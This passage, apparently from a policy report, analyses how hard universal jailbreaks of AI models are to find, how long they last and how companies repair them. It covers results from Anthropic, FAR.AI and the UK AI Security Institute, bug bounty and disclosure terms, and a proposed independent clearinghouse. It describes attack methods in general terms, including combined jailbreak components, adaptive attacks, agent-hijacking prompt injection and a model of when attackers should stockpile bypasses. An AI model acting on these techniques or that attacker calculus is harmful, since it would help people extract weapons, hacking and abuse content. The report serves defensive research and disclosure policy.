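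EU authorities opened investigations of X under the Digital Services Act and data protection law, according to Tech Policy Press. Vergnolle argues that the Digital Services Act should have helped to prevent the scandal, because it requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. X's risk reports never assessed Grok. On this view, the EU needed to enforce its existing rules more than it needed a new ban. Those rules might well have prompted X to test the feature before releasing it to everyone, but they would not cover an undressing app that isn't run by a large platform. The Commission's investigation of Grok was still open in early December 2026, eleven months after the images spread.

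## How hard repeatable bypasses are to find and how long they last

To show a regulator that its protections are adequate, a company needs to know how much work it takes to find a bypass that keeps working and how long that bypass lasts. Published estimates of the work range from ten minutes to thousands of hours. Much of this variation reflects real differences between products, but some of it comes from differences in who searched and what the testers counted as a success.

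### Anthropic's tests of its own classifiers

In its first large test, Anthropic put a prototype of its classifiers on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and offered outsiders up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that drew detailed answers to ten prohibited questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying over two months, and nobody succeeded. But the prototype also refused too many harmless requests and used too much computing power to be practical, so the result doesn't show that a usable filter would do as well.

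Anthropic then improved the classifiers and tested them with 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts. This is the test in which the success rate fell from 86% to 4.4%, so about 440 attempts still worked. The two results are compatible because an automated attempt only had to get one prohibited answer, and hundreds of narrow bypasses can exist without one that works on all ten questions.

In the public challenge of February 2025, people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody answered all eight in the first five days, and four entrants did so in the last two. The number of successes depends on the definition:

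| What counts as a success | Entrants |
|---|---|
| An answer to the first question | 339 |
| Detailed answers to all eight questions | 4 |
| All eight, with a universal or borderline-universal jailbreak | 2 |
| All eight, with a clearly universal jailbreak | 1 |

The borderline entrant had to change the jailbreak substantially for some questions and supply parts of the last answer. A beginner who didn't know those parts would have struggled to copy the method. Anthropic paid the four winners, one of them a team of two, a total of $55,000, including $20,000 for the universal jailbreak.

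One universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours is not clearly worse than none in 3,000. If discoveries happen at random at a steady rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in t hours is e^(−λt). At one discovery per 3,700 hours, a 3,000-hour test would find nothing 44% of the time. The first test counted only universal jailbreaks, so comparing its zero with all four winners from the second test would be a mistake. Using four discoveries instead of one would lower the 44% to 4%, which could wrongly suggest that the protections had become weaker. Even comparing only universal jailbreaks is rough, because an expert gets more done in an hour than a beginner.

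The challenge was also easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned immediately from an automated grader whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal use it could have investigated accounts that repeatedly triggered them and fixed any weakness it found.

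In January 2026, Anthropic reported that testers had spent 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts on the successor system without finding a universal jailbreak. If testers found universal jailbreaks at the same rate as in the public challenge, a test of that length would still find none 63% of the time, so this result alone doesn't establish that the new system is stronger. The testers also found only one high-risk weakness, the lowest rate Anthropic has measured for any of its designs, and this is better evidence of an improvement. Some bypasses of the earlier classifiers damaged the model's answers, cutting its score on a test of advanced science from 74% to as low as 32%. Others did less damage, and Anthropic expects attackers to look for more of those.

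### FAR.AI's comparison of four models

Anthropic tested its own products under its own rules, so its figures can't be compared with another company's. In *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Timm, Struppek and colleagues at the nonprofit FAR.AI sent the same jailbreaks to models from four companies in June and July 2026. They built 1,500 jailbreaks from mostly public components, combining 1,000 at random and having an experienced tester choose the other 500 combinations.

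They wrote 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and hacking. Half were technical requests that specialists had reviewed, and half were openly harmful. Sending every jailbreak with every request to four models would have taken more than two million prompts, so the researchers used a three-stage filter:

1. A jailbreak had to work on at least four of eight requests in an area.
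2. If it passed, it had to work on at least 12 of 24 new requests in the same area.
3. If it passed again, it faced all 72 requests in the area and counted as universal if it worked on at least 54 of them, or 75%.

The first two stages save work without losing many good jailbreaks. A jailbreak with a 75% chance of working on each request has about a 97% chance of passing both. The third stage removes jailbreaks that passed the earlier stages by luck. A jailbreak with a 50% success rate passes the first stage 64% of the time, but has almost no chance of working on 54 requests out of 72.

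| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by an expert | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |

The costs assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so they are more useful for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would spend. The price can be even lower for a jailbreak that covers a single area. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's summary for general readers, puts the cost of a universal hacking jailbreak for Grok 4.5 at $24.

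Expertise made a large difference on the two weaker models. About 6% of the random combinations were universal on Grok 4.5, compared with 77% of the expert's. Both sets of jailbreaks did best against the same models in the same areas, so the expert did not seem to uncover new kinds of weakness. However, more of the expert's jailbreaks worked in three or more areas.

The counts for Grok and Gemini are probably too low. FAR.AI's automated judge agreed with human graders on 89% of 600 answers, but it missed 23.6% of the real successes and counted 2.3% of the failures as successes. If those error rates applied throughout, a jailbreak that worked on 80% of requests would score about 62% and would not be counted. But FAR.AI did not check whether the answers were accurate, so some of the jailbreaks it counted may have produced instructions that wouldn't work.

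The 75% threshold mainly measures breadth, so the counts don't give the chance that a request that worked once will work again.

Even if none of 1,000 random combinations is a universal jailbreak, the true share could still be about 0.3%. More importantly, this limit applies only to ready-made jailbreaks. FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks, which adjust to the model's replies and cost more to run. Some models that resist fixed attacks do badly against adaptive ones. On a 100-point scale, *aiXamine* (2026) scored Gemini 3 at 94.9 against a set of direct jailbreaks and 20 against an adaptive attack. GPT-5 fell from 98.8 to 75, and Claude 4.5 only from 99.5 to 96. These models are older than the ones FAR.AI tested, but the gaps are a good reason not to treat finding no universal jailbreak among fixed attacks as a general measure of security.

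Fable 5's record also looks less perfect when testers count each request separately. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) used automated attackers and a list of 7,826 harmful requests. The strongest attack succeeded on 5.0% of requests to Fable 5 and 8.5% of those to Claude Opus 4.8. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks in either model, but the list covered many subjects outside FAR.AI's five areas, and Fable 5 was weakest on misinformation. The newer Fable 5.1 did worse, at 8.8%, but the researchers had switched to a different attacking model by then, so the higher rate doesn't show that Anthropic's protections had weakened.

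### How long it takes an expert

The UK government's AI Security Institute measures how long its own specialists take to find a universal jailbreak. It counts a jailbreak as universal only if it reliably produces prohibited answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without protections. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who works at the institute, said that such a jailbreak has to support a harmful project that takes many exchanges with the model, not just produce a single toxic reply.

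The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. On the first, an expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness that produced answers about biological misuse. On the second, getting such answers took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new jailbreak. By the time of the report, the institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested, including models released as late as October 2025.

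The improvement was uneven. Davies put the time at five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. He also said open-weight models, which anyone can download, were 15 times easier to bypass. A more intelligent model is not necessarily harder to jailbreak. The institute found that scores on a test of scientific ability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks. It attributes most of the difference to how much effort companies put into their protections.

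In 2026, the institute's testers took six hours to develop a universal hacking jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder. It worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI supplied, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI updated its protections several times in response, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked.

FAR.AI tested GPT-5.5 in the week of 29 June and found no universal jailbreaks. OpenAI's repairs may have worked, or FAR.AI's fixed attacks may have been too simple to find what experts at the UK AI Security Institute had found. In February 2026, the institute announced a method that automates part of the search by generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

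The way the hours were counted exaggerates the difference between the six or seven hours the institute's specialists needed and the 3,700 hours that produced one universal jailbreak in Anthropic's public challenge. The 3,700 hours include time spent by people who gave up early, and the specialists' recorded times don't include their years of practice. The institute expects a novice to need far longer than its experts did.

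Companies can also search on a scale that no volunteer could match. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the company used over 700,000 hours of processor time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, equivalent to running one high-end chip for 80 years. OpenAI continues the search after release, so a bypass that an attacker finds in a few hours may stop working soon afterwards.

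### Repairing a bypass

The simplest repair is to block the exact prompt reported. This takes little work and rarely affects other users, but it may fail as soon as an attacker rewords the prompt. Timm and colleagues expected companies to have blocked widely shared prompts, so they wrote new prompts that used the same methods.

The results on Grok 4.5 suggest that blocking prompts one at a time would help little. The components could form more than 100 million combinations, and if the random sample is roughly representative, over six million of these would be universal on the model. Many would be near-copies of one another, but an attacker who lost one could still find a replacement for about $58.

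A broader repair is to retrain a classifier on a whole class of requests and answers. Anthropic starts with written rules about what to allow and block, such as allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. It has Claude write many examples of both kinds, translates them into other languages and rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks. It trains the classifiers on the results, along with harmless requests to limit false alarms. When someone finds a new bypass, Anthropic can revise the rules and generate new examples, and the retrained classifier may catch variants that nobody has tried yet.

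Companies can also retrain the model itself. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI used automated attackers to generate training examples but kept at least one out of the training. That attacker supplied half the prompts in each fixed jailbreak test. A model that had only learned to recognise the attacks it trained on would do badly on that half. When users or testers report a jailbreak, OpenAI reproduces it, repairs the weakness and tests again.

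Broader repairs usually block more harmless requests. Anthropic's first practical classifiers increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 conversations, which could be due to chance. They also raised computing costs by 23.7%. The successor system refused 0.05% of harmless requests during a month of real use and added about 1% to computing costs. In a service that receives ten million harmless requests a day, a false-alarm rate of 0.38% would block 38,000 of them, and 0.05% would block 5,000.

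Even the lower rate makes it hard to identify attackers. If 100 people a day tried to jailbreak that service, false alarms would outnumber them by fifty to one. A company that closed an account after every blocked request would mostly punish innocent users, so it has to allow some failed attempts before it acts, and attackers can use those attempts to search for a bypass.

OpenAI accepted more false alarms with GPT-5.6 Sol. The model's protections against hacking block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. OpenAI acknowledges that this causes friction for legitimate users, who can retry a blocked request on a less capable model. According to AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, Anthropic made a similar tradeoff when it repaired Fable 5, which returned to users on 1 July 2026, less than three weeks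 after the US government restricted it.

Little published evidence shows how quickly variants return, because most tests examine a model only once. FAR.AI, however, tested two versions of Grok about two weeks apart. The expert's combinations included ten universal jailbreaks for biological requests on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, the newer model had as many as before or more. SpaceXAI had apparently closed one weakness without fixing the others, so the upgrade would not have hindered an attacker interested in explosives.

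Repair time matters in relation to search time. Suppose an attacker takes F days to find a bypass, uses it for R days until the company repairs it, and then starts again:

share of time with a working bypass = R / (F + R)

If an attacker takes one day to find a bypass and the company takes thirty days to repair it, the attacker has a working bypass 97% of the time. If those times are reversed, the share falls to 3%. To limit it to 20%, the company must finish each repair in a quarter of the time the search took. Against a team that needed six hours, as the institute's testers did with GPT-5.5, the company would have to finish each repair within an hour and a half.

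Anthropic's forecast of no more than one day in every five to ten is easier to meet because it counts only jailbreaks that are publicly available. A company can't start fixing a bypass until it knows about it, so a private bypass could last much longer than a public one.

### Whether attackers save their best bypasses

Using a bypass gives the company a chance to notice and fix it, so an attacker might save a good one until a more capable model comes out. The essay *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* argues that companies may overestimate their protections because they see only the attacks that people are willing to reveal.

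The essay sets out the choice as a simple model. A bypass has a half-life of h months, so the chance that it still works after a wait of Δ months is 2^(−Δ/h). The half-life covers every way it could stop working, including repairs and a failure to transfer to the next model. Using the bypass today is worth 1 unit, and its value grows by another unit each time the abilities of AI models double, which takes τ months. The expected value of waiting is:

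U(Δ) = (1 + Δ/τ) × 2^(−Δ/h)

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best time to wait, Δ* = h/ln 2 − τ, or zero if that number is negative. Waiting helps the attacker only when the half-life is longer than about 0.69τ. The essay uses a doubling time of 4.3 months from METR, a research organisation that tracks how long a task AI models can complete. At that rate, an attacker does best by immediately using any bypass with a half-life under three months.

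This reasoning assumes the attacker can use the bypass only once. If using it today left it intact, the attacker could use it both today and later, and would have no reason to wait. Let q be the chance that using it today leads to a repair, and let V be the expected value of waiting for the best moment, where using it today is worth 1. Using it today and trying again later is worth 1 + (1 − q)V, so waiting is better only if q is greater than 1/V.

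| Half-life of the bypass | Best wait | Chance it still works then | Value of waiting (using it now = 1) | Waiting is better if the chance of exposure is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | almost none | over 99% | 1.0 | almost 100% |
| 6 months | 4 months | 60% | 1.2 | 82% |
| 12 months | 13 months | 47% | 1.9 | 53% |
| 24 months | 30 months | 42% | 3.4 | 30% |

If the bypass has a half-life of six months, saving it makes sense for an attacker only when a single use is very likely to expose it. That seems unlikely for a few inconspicuous requests. The activist in Anthropic's 2026 report ran a hacking campaign for a month using stolen keys, and the jailbreak that NBC News reported to OpenAI apparently still worked on several models when the article came out. Both cases involved older or less protected models, and monitoring has improved since. Still, they suggest that using a good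 bypass sparingly is often better for an attacker than not using it.

The answer changes if a bypass lasts a long time. The essay compares jailbreaks to secret flaws in ordinary software, which by one estimate survive for a median of about five years before someone discovers and discloses them. Jailbreaks probably don't last that long on well-defended products, because companies replace their models every few months and retest known bypasses on the new ones. But a method can keep working after its original wording fails, as FAR.AI showed with adapted versions of public jailbreaks on Grok and Gemini.

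The essay calls it reasonably likely that some well-funded groups are stockpiling jailbreaks, but gives no documented case. In February 2026, Anthropic said it knew of no public universal jailbreak since its new protections began. That fits with stockpiling, but it fits equally well with hardly anyone having found one. If attackers were saving bypasses for stronger models, some should have appeared when those models came out. In September, Anthropic reported almost no misuse of its Fable and Mythos models. This is evidence against stockpiling, but it is weak because the report covers only misuse the company detected.

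A sudden wave of better jailbreaks wouldn't prove that attackers had been saving them, either. According to the essay, many skilled hackers may have ignored AI models until now because the models were too weak to help them. If a stronger release drew their interest, their first attacks would look much like saved bypasses.

An attacker who can find another universal jailbreak for $58, as on Grok 4.5, loses little when the company blocks the first, and so has little reason to keep it secret. On Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, a replacement might take an expert weeks, so losing a bypass would be much more serious. Better protections may therefore give attackers a stronger reason to hide what they find, and the public record would then make those protections look stronger than they are.

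The argument applies mainly to hacking and weapons, where a more capable model gives the attacker more help. A harasser who wants a fake nude of a classmate gains almost nothing from waiting for a better model, and a fraudster can already get convincing emails from current models.

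## What AI companies accept, pay for and rule out

AI companies take reports of bypasses through bug bounties, which offer money, and disclosure programmes, which usually offer only recognition and some legal protection. Reproducibility can determine whether a company accepts a report, and it can also raise the payment. Among jailbreaks, those that work on many requests earn the largest rewards.

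### Reproducibility as a condition

A company can't easily fix a failure that its staff can't reproduce. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* reports that in 2024, even a well-written report with a clear video was sometimes not enough for Google's staff to reproduce a failure. When staff try a prompt and the failure doesn't occur, they can't tell whether they made a mistake, the report is wrong, or the failure occurs about once in a hundred attempts.

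To have at least a 95% chance of seeing a jailbreak succeed, staff need 299 attempts if it works 1% of the time and five if it works 50% of the time.

OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, which opened in March 2026, pays for prompt injections that take over a victim's AI agent and make it leak private information or do something harmful, but only if the attack works at least 50% of the time (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI gives no reason for this threshold. It lets staff check a report quickly, although the person reporting needs closer to fifty trials than ten to show that an attack meets it.

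A less reliable prompt injection can still hurt many people, because the attacker doesn't need it to work on any particular victim. If 1,000 agents read a web page containing an injection that works 10% of the time, about 100 users become victims, but on a strict reading of OpenAI's rule, reporting it would earn nothing. An injection that works 60% of the time on a page read by 20 agents would qualify, though it would affect only about 12 users.

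OpenAI also considers reproducibility when it sets rewards. According to SecurityWeek, researchers can earn up to $7,500 for severe, consistently reproducible flaws if they also recommend clear steps for fixing them. OpenAI has the final say over the amount. An injection that works 55% of the time meets the entry condition, but OpenAI might not consider it consistent enough for the top reward.

Other companies set a condition without giving a number. In *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) studied 264 companies, 48 of which mention AI flaws in their policies. These companies' reasons for excluding some flaws included a lack of demonstrable impact (counted eight times) and a lack of reproducibility (five times). Meta, for example, referred to flaws that "cannot consistently be reproduced". Some of the companies most open to AI reports accept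 a normally excluded flaw if the researcher can reproduce it or demonstrate it convincingly.

Meta's "consistently" test suits ordinary software better than AI models, because many software flaws appear every time someone follows the same steps. A jailbreak that works 30% of the time would arguably fail the test, but a user who keeps trying would soon get a prohibited answer.

### Why most programmes exclude ordinary jailbreaks

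OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty excludes ordinary jailbreaks, however reliably they work. OpenAI's examples are jailbreaks that make a model use rude language or give information easily found with a search engine, which add little or nothing to what a user could already do. The company may make exceptions for flaws that lead directly to user harm and have a specific fix. It also runs private bounties for particular dangers, such as help with biological weapons.

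Google (2023) based its rules on who is affected. A prompt injection qualified for a reward if it changed a victim's account without the victim seeing it, but a jailbreak in the user's own session did not qualify. Google explained in 2024 that the effect of such a jailbreak on users is hard to assess. This argument is reasonable for a chatbot that swears at its user, but much weaker for fraud or fake nude images, because the victims are outside the session.

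Google's other reasons concern the number of jailbreaks. It rewards only the first person to report a flaw, and it has trouble deciding whether two jailbreaks are the same. It also thinks any model may have infinitely many jailbreaks, which would make it infeasible to stop them all. FAR.AI's results for Grok 4.5 support both points, because they imply over six million universal jailbreaks. Paying $500 for each would cost over $3 billion.

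These are good reasons not to pay for every jailbreak, but they don't justify refusing reports of the most dangerous ones. A company could select those by setting a minimum success rate and breadth, and could pay only once for each underlying method. In 2024, Google itself planned to give some researchers grants to study jailbreaks, partly to develop ways of measuring their impact and spotting duplicates.

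Google opened a separate AI bounty in October 2025. It pays up to $30,000 for exceptional reports, according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*, but SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that the program still excludes jailbreaks. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025), in *How we’re securing the AI frontier*, direct people to report jailbreaks through the feedback buttons in Google's products, which record the model version and user context that Google's safety teams need to diagnose the problem.

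*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides some independent support for this argument. It compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws. Developers told the researchers that to repair a flaw, they need to know the model, its version, how the user accessed it and where the user was. Most of the systems asked only for the model's name or left the other details to an open-ended field.

A feedback button is a poor way to report a repeatable bypass. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's, they could label an answer as unsafe but could not describe the method that produced it, and nobody acknowledged the report. A researcher who had measured a 90% success rate over fifty trials could not report that rate through the button. Google would presumably receive up to 45 complaints about bad answers and have no way to tell that they came from one jailbreak.

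SpaceXAI also excludes jailbreaks from its bounty and asks people to email them to its safety team. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed the team a universal jailbreak and screenshots, including redacted evidence of step-by-step instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. This is one person's experience, and SpaceXAI may have acted on the report without telling him.

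Piao and colleagues found the same reluctance across the industry. Only 11 policies took a position on jailbreaks, and three of those accepted them, compared with 10 out of 14 for prompt injection. Of the 264 companies, 96 (36%) had no public way to report any flaw. Many of those companies sell data-analysis tools rather than chatbots. Only 8% of companies that provide AI models had no reporting channel, so a researcher can usually report a jailbreak, but the company may not accept it. The study ended in 2025, before several of the current programmes opened.

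### How Microsoft and CERT/CC judge content failures

Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only developers of leading models that offer a concrete way to report jailbreaks. Microsoft is at least a partial exception, because it invites reports of harmful content from its finished AI products.

Microsoft rates the severity of security flaws but not of content failures. A prompt injection that steals another user's data is "Critical" if the victim doesn't have to do anything and "Important" if the victim has to click on something. For a content failure, Microsoft decides only whether it is in scope, meaning whether the company will investigate it.

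Microsoft names three factors: the depth of the answer, whether the information is available elsewhere, and how the user interacted with the model. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the answer must contain information not readily available to the public. For crime in general, it must significantly reduce the effort, expertise or resources required. These rules are mainly about capability gain. Microsoft doesn't name reproducibility as a factor, although its list is not exhaustive.

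Accepting or rejecting reports doesn't rank the accepted ones. If one jailbreak produces a detailed weapons answer once in a hundred attempts and another produces it every time, both might be in scope, and Microsoft's published rules don't indicate which one the company would repair first. Its staff may well rank them internally.

In 2024, Microsoft argued that a jailbreak should have no severity of its own and that companies should rate its consequences instead. If only the user sees a harmful answer, Microsoft considers it an isolated incident. If other people can see it, or the system acts on it automatically, Microsoft considers the incident more severe.

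Rating the consequences makes sense, since the same technique might produce a rude poem or instructions for a poison. But a harmful answer is not isolated if thousands of people can get it with the same bypass, even though each person sees only their own answer. And if a company receives a report before anyone has misused the bypass, it has to predict the consequences, so it needs to know how often the bypass works and for whom.

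The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a public body at Carnegie Mellon University, has also rated jailbreaks, with more weight on how widely they work. It collects reports of software flaws and helps the affected companies fix them. Its *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) covers one jailbreak that affected eight AI services and another that affected seven. Each worked with almost exactly the same wording on every service it affected.

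CERT/CC considered the jailbreaks "of low severity on their own" but thought that their transfer between models, which made them a systemic problem, increased the risk of an attack. The low rating is hard to evaluate because CERT/CC published no success rates and did not compare the prohibited answers with what a user could find elsewhere. It warned that the jailbreaks could produce instructions about weapons, phishing and malware, which would not be a low-severity problem if the instructions were accurate and hard to get by other means.

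Reports about child sexual abuse material need different treatment, because testing a bypass could produce illegal images. Microsoft's security team doesn't accept these reports and directs people to the reporting features in its products. Of the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues compared, only one included guidance on such material.

### Payments for universal jailbreaks

The two largest jailbreak rewards are for universal jailbreaks that produce prohibited answers about biology. In July, OpenAI (2026) raised its reward from $25,000 to $50,000 and turned a temporary bounty into a permanent private programme. The full reward requires a jailbreak that defeats a set of biosafety tests OpenAI chose in advance, though the company may pay smaller amounts for partial successes.

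Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak. The maximum was $15,000 in August 2024, according to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*. Anthropic defines a universal jailbreak as a general technique that "reliably elicits policy-violating responses" whatever the request. Accepted participants get a set of harmful biology questions and free access to a version of Anthropic's latest model with the same classifiers its customers face. The payment depends on how detailed and accurate the model's answers are.

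0DIN, a bug bounty backed by Mozilla, pays for flaws found in other companies' models. According to 0DIN's *AI Bug Bounty*, the payment depends on what a flaw can do, how reproducible it is and how widely it affects AI systems. The lowest tier, $500, includes bypasses that work on a standard version of a model. The next tier, $2,500, includes bypasses that transfer, meaning they work on models from different companies.

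0DIN's *Program Scope* gives a lower range of $500 to $1,000 for ordinary jailbreaks, and some earn nothing. For instance, 0DIN doesn't accept bypasses that get Claude to talk about illegal drugs. 0DIN also sells tests and detection tools built from the flaws it buys. A bypass that works only once would be of little use in those products, so 0DIN has a commercial reason as well as a safety reason to care about reproducibility.

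| Programme | What it rewards | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's biology bounty | A universal jailbreak that defeats preset tests | $50,000, or less for a partial success |
| Anthropic's biology bounty | A new universal jailbreak with detailed, accurate answers | Up to $35,000 |
| OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty | A severe, consistently reproducible flaw, excluding ordinary jailbreaks | Up to $7,500 |
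| 0DIN | An ordinary jailbreak | $500 to $1,000 |

OpenAI pays at least fifty times as much for a universal biology jailbreak as 0DIN does for an ordinary one. The universal jailbreak's breadth accounts for only part of the difference, because a biology jailbreak also has to get past much stronger protections and produces more dangerous answers.

Neither biology bounty publishes a minimum success rate per attempt. Suppose a programme asks for answers to ten questions, and a jailbreak works 5% of the time on each. A tester could collect all ten answers in about 200 attempts and submit them as proof. The answers would show that the jailbreak covers all ten questions, but they would look the same as answers from a jailbreak that worked every time. The company would have to repeat the attempts to find out how reliable the jailbreak is. Anthropic's definition includes the word "reliably", so Anthropic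 may well do this.

Paying mainly for complete success probably also affects who takes part. Anthropic's public challenge produced one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours, and at that rate a $35,000 reward works out at about $9 an hour. An expert who needed only six hours, as the UK AI Security Institute's testers did with a hacking jailbreak for GPT-5.5, would earn over $8,000 an hour from a $50,000 reward. The rewards are therefore worth pursuing only for a few specialists, unless the company also pays well for partial findings.

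### Secrecy agreements and self-grading

Participants in both biology bounties must sign a non-disclosure agreement. Under Anthropic's, they may reveal that the programme exists and that they take part. They need the company's consent to discuss any jailbreak with anyone outside the programme, even one the company has already fixed. OpenAI's agreement covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave.

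Barton-Cooper and Gleave are among the strongest critics of these terms. Barton-Cooper has found universal jailbreaks in several companies' models, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers and governments. They have first-hand experience of the reporting process and would benefit from the changes they propose.

They accept that researchers should keep a working jailbreak secret until the company has had time to fix it, but they object to secrecy with no end date. Computer security researchers traditionally waited a few months and then published. A 2024 version of the rules for OpenAI's ordinary security bounty came close to this custom, with a 90-day target for authorising disclosure. Google asks for reasonable notice but doesn't try to control what researchers publish afterwards. In 2024 it wrote, "We buy bugs, not silence". However, Google's bounty excludes jailbreaks,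 and the companies that pay the most for jailbreaks require researchers to keep them secret.

Jailbreaks may need to stay secret for longer than ordinary software flaws, because a repaired jailbreak can return in a new model and someone who understands the method may find a wording that still works. This justifies withholding the prompts, but not hiding that a universal jailbreak existed, how often it worked or how long the repair took. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose something similar: agreements would keep full prompts and harmful answers secret but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a repair or a fixed period.

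Secrecy does the most harm when a jailbreak works on several companies' models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say the agreements don't make clear whether a researcher who reports a jailbreak to one company may warn the others. If not, the jailbreaks that transfer to the most models, and so threaten the most users, are the hardest for their discoverers to get fixed everywhere. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has arranged for members including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to share information about such problems. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the companies to publish how much they use this arrangement.

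Barton-Cooper and Gleave also object to companies grading reports about their own products by rules that outsiders can't see. A company that advertises its resistance to jailbreaks has a reason to rate a successful one as minor, and companies may rate the same jailbreak very differently. In Gleave's experience, developers listen to FAR.AI but dispute the severity of its findings and set their own timetables for repair. The criticism is plausible, but it is based on incentives and personal experience. They don't compare company grades with those of independent experts, so the size of any bias is unknown.

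Companies may have a legitimate reason to keep some grading rules private, because a detailed description of what makes a biology answer most dangerous could help someone trying to build a weapon. Publishing a minimum success rate, such as OpenAI's 50% rule, carries no such risk. Researchers can also check whether they meet it before submitting, whereas only the company can apply a secret standard for how detailed an answer must be.

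Anthropic uses more open terms for hacking. After the US government's action over Fable 5, it opened a channel for reporting hacking jailbreaks in that model. Anyone can submit a report without signing a non-disclosure agreement. They can also agree a publication date with Anthropic and warn other affected companies. Anthropic pays nothing for reports made through the channel. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the channel's openness to government pressure rather than to any difference in danger between hacking and biology. Anthropic evidently thinks it can accept reports of dangerous jailbreaks without requiring permanent secrecy.

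Strict terms may also push researchers towards worse options. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, many people who find jailbreaks publish them on X instead, and Anthropic itself has warned that a lack of well-paid, legitimate channels could tempt someone to sell a jailbreak on the black market. They also cite complaints on the forum Hacker News about the secrecy agreement for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 bounty, though we can't tell from a few angry comments how many skilled people stayed away.

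Fear of lawsuits may explain some companies' silence. Legal scholars have warned that documenting a danger creates evidence for a future victim's case, so a company may prefer not to acknowledge a report. Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't identify a company that ignored a report for this reason, and outsiders couldn't tell whether a company was avoiding liability or had an overworked safety team.

### An independent clearinghouse

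Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organisation to take over much of this work. It would accept reports all year, grade them by one published standard, and notify every affected company and the relevant government bodies at the same time. Companies would fund the rewards and have a limited period to make repairs before the researcher could publish. The organisation would also publish how many jailbreaks had been found in each model, how severe they were and how long repairs took, which would fill a large gap in the public evidence about durability.

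A clearinghouse would need to protect the jailbreaks it held. If each recipient had a 1% chance of leaking a working jailbreak before it was fixed, sending it to twelve companies would create an 11% chance of at least one leak. The clearinghouse could reduce the risk by testing the jailbreak first and sending the full method only to companies whose models it defeated.

In March 2025, Longpre and Appel called for better protection for outside researchers and shared systems for reporting flaws in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*. Longpre and colleagues then consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and built part of such a system, an open-source reporting tool called FLARE-AI.

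FLARE-AI is meant to replace many separate forms for reporting AI flaws with one. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that reporting a single flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more. The existing forms have between 7 and 53 fields, and information entered in one often doesn't fit another. FLARE-AI has up to 30 questions, depending on the flaw, and six of them are required. Users can choose which developers, security bodies and incident databases should receive the report. If a report involves child sexual abuse material, FLARE-AI directs the user to the appropriate authorities and doesn't accept the material itself.

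The researchers released FLARE-AI as a demonstration on 1 July 2026, when it delivered reports to only a few organisations. CERT/CC plans to connect it to its process for coordinating repairs, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU researchers help close a critical security gap across AI platforms*. AI flaws could then receive standard identification numbers, as software flaws do, and everyone who uses an affected product could be notified.

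FLARE-AI would solve the problem of telling several companies about a jailbreak that works on all their models. But it doesn't pay researchers or independently grade how severe jailbreaks are, so each company would still decide how serious a report is and whether to act on it.

CERT/CC's experience with the two jailbreaks in 2025 suggests that a clearinghouse would also struggle to get answers. It notified five companies on 6 March, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April, and published its notice on 25 April. The notice includes a statement from only one of the seven, the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which called the problem a traditional jailbreak rather than a flaw in its system's architecture. CERT/CC also says in the notice that various companies had responded and changed their services to prevent the jailbreaks, so some may have done so without commenting publicly.

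CERT/CC's low rating also shows that an independent grader won't necessarily rate jailbreaks as more serious than the companies do. Such a grader would have less reason to protect a company's reputation, but it would still need to measure how often a jailbreak works, how many kinds of request it covers and how useful the answers are.

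## Scales for scoring severity, and the Claude Fable 5 dispute

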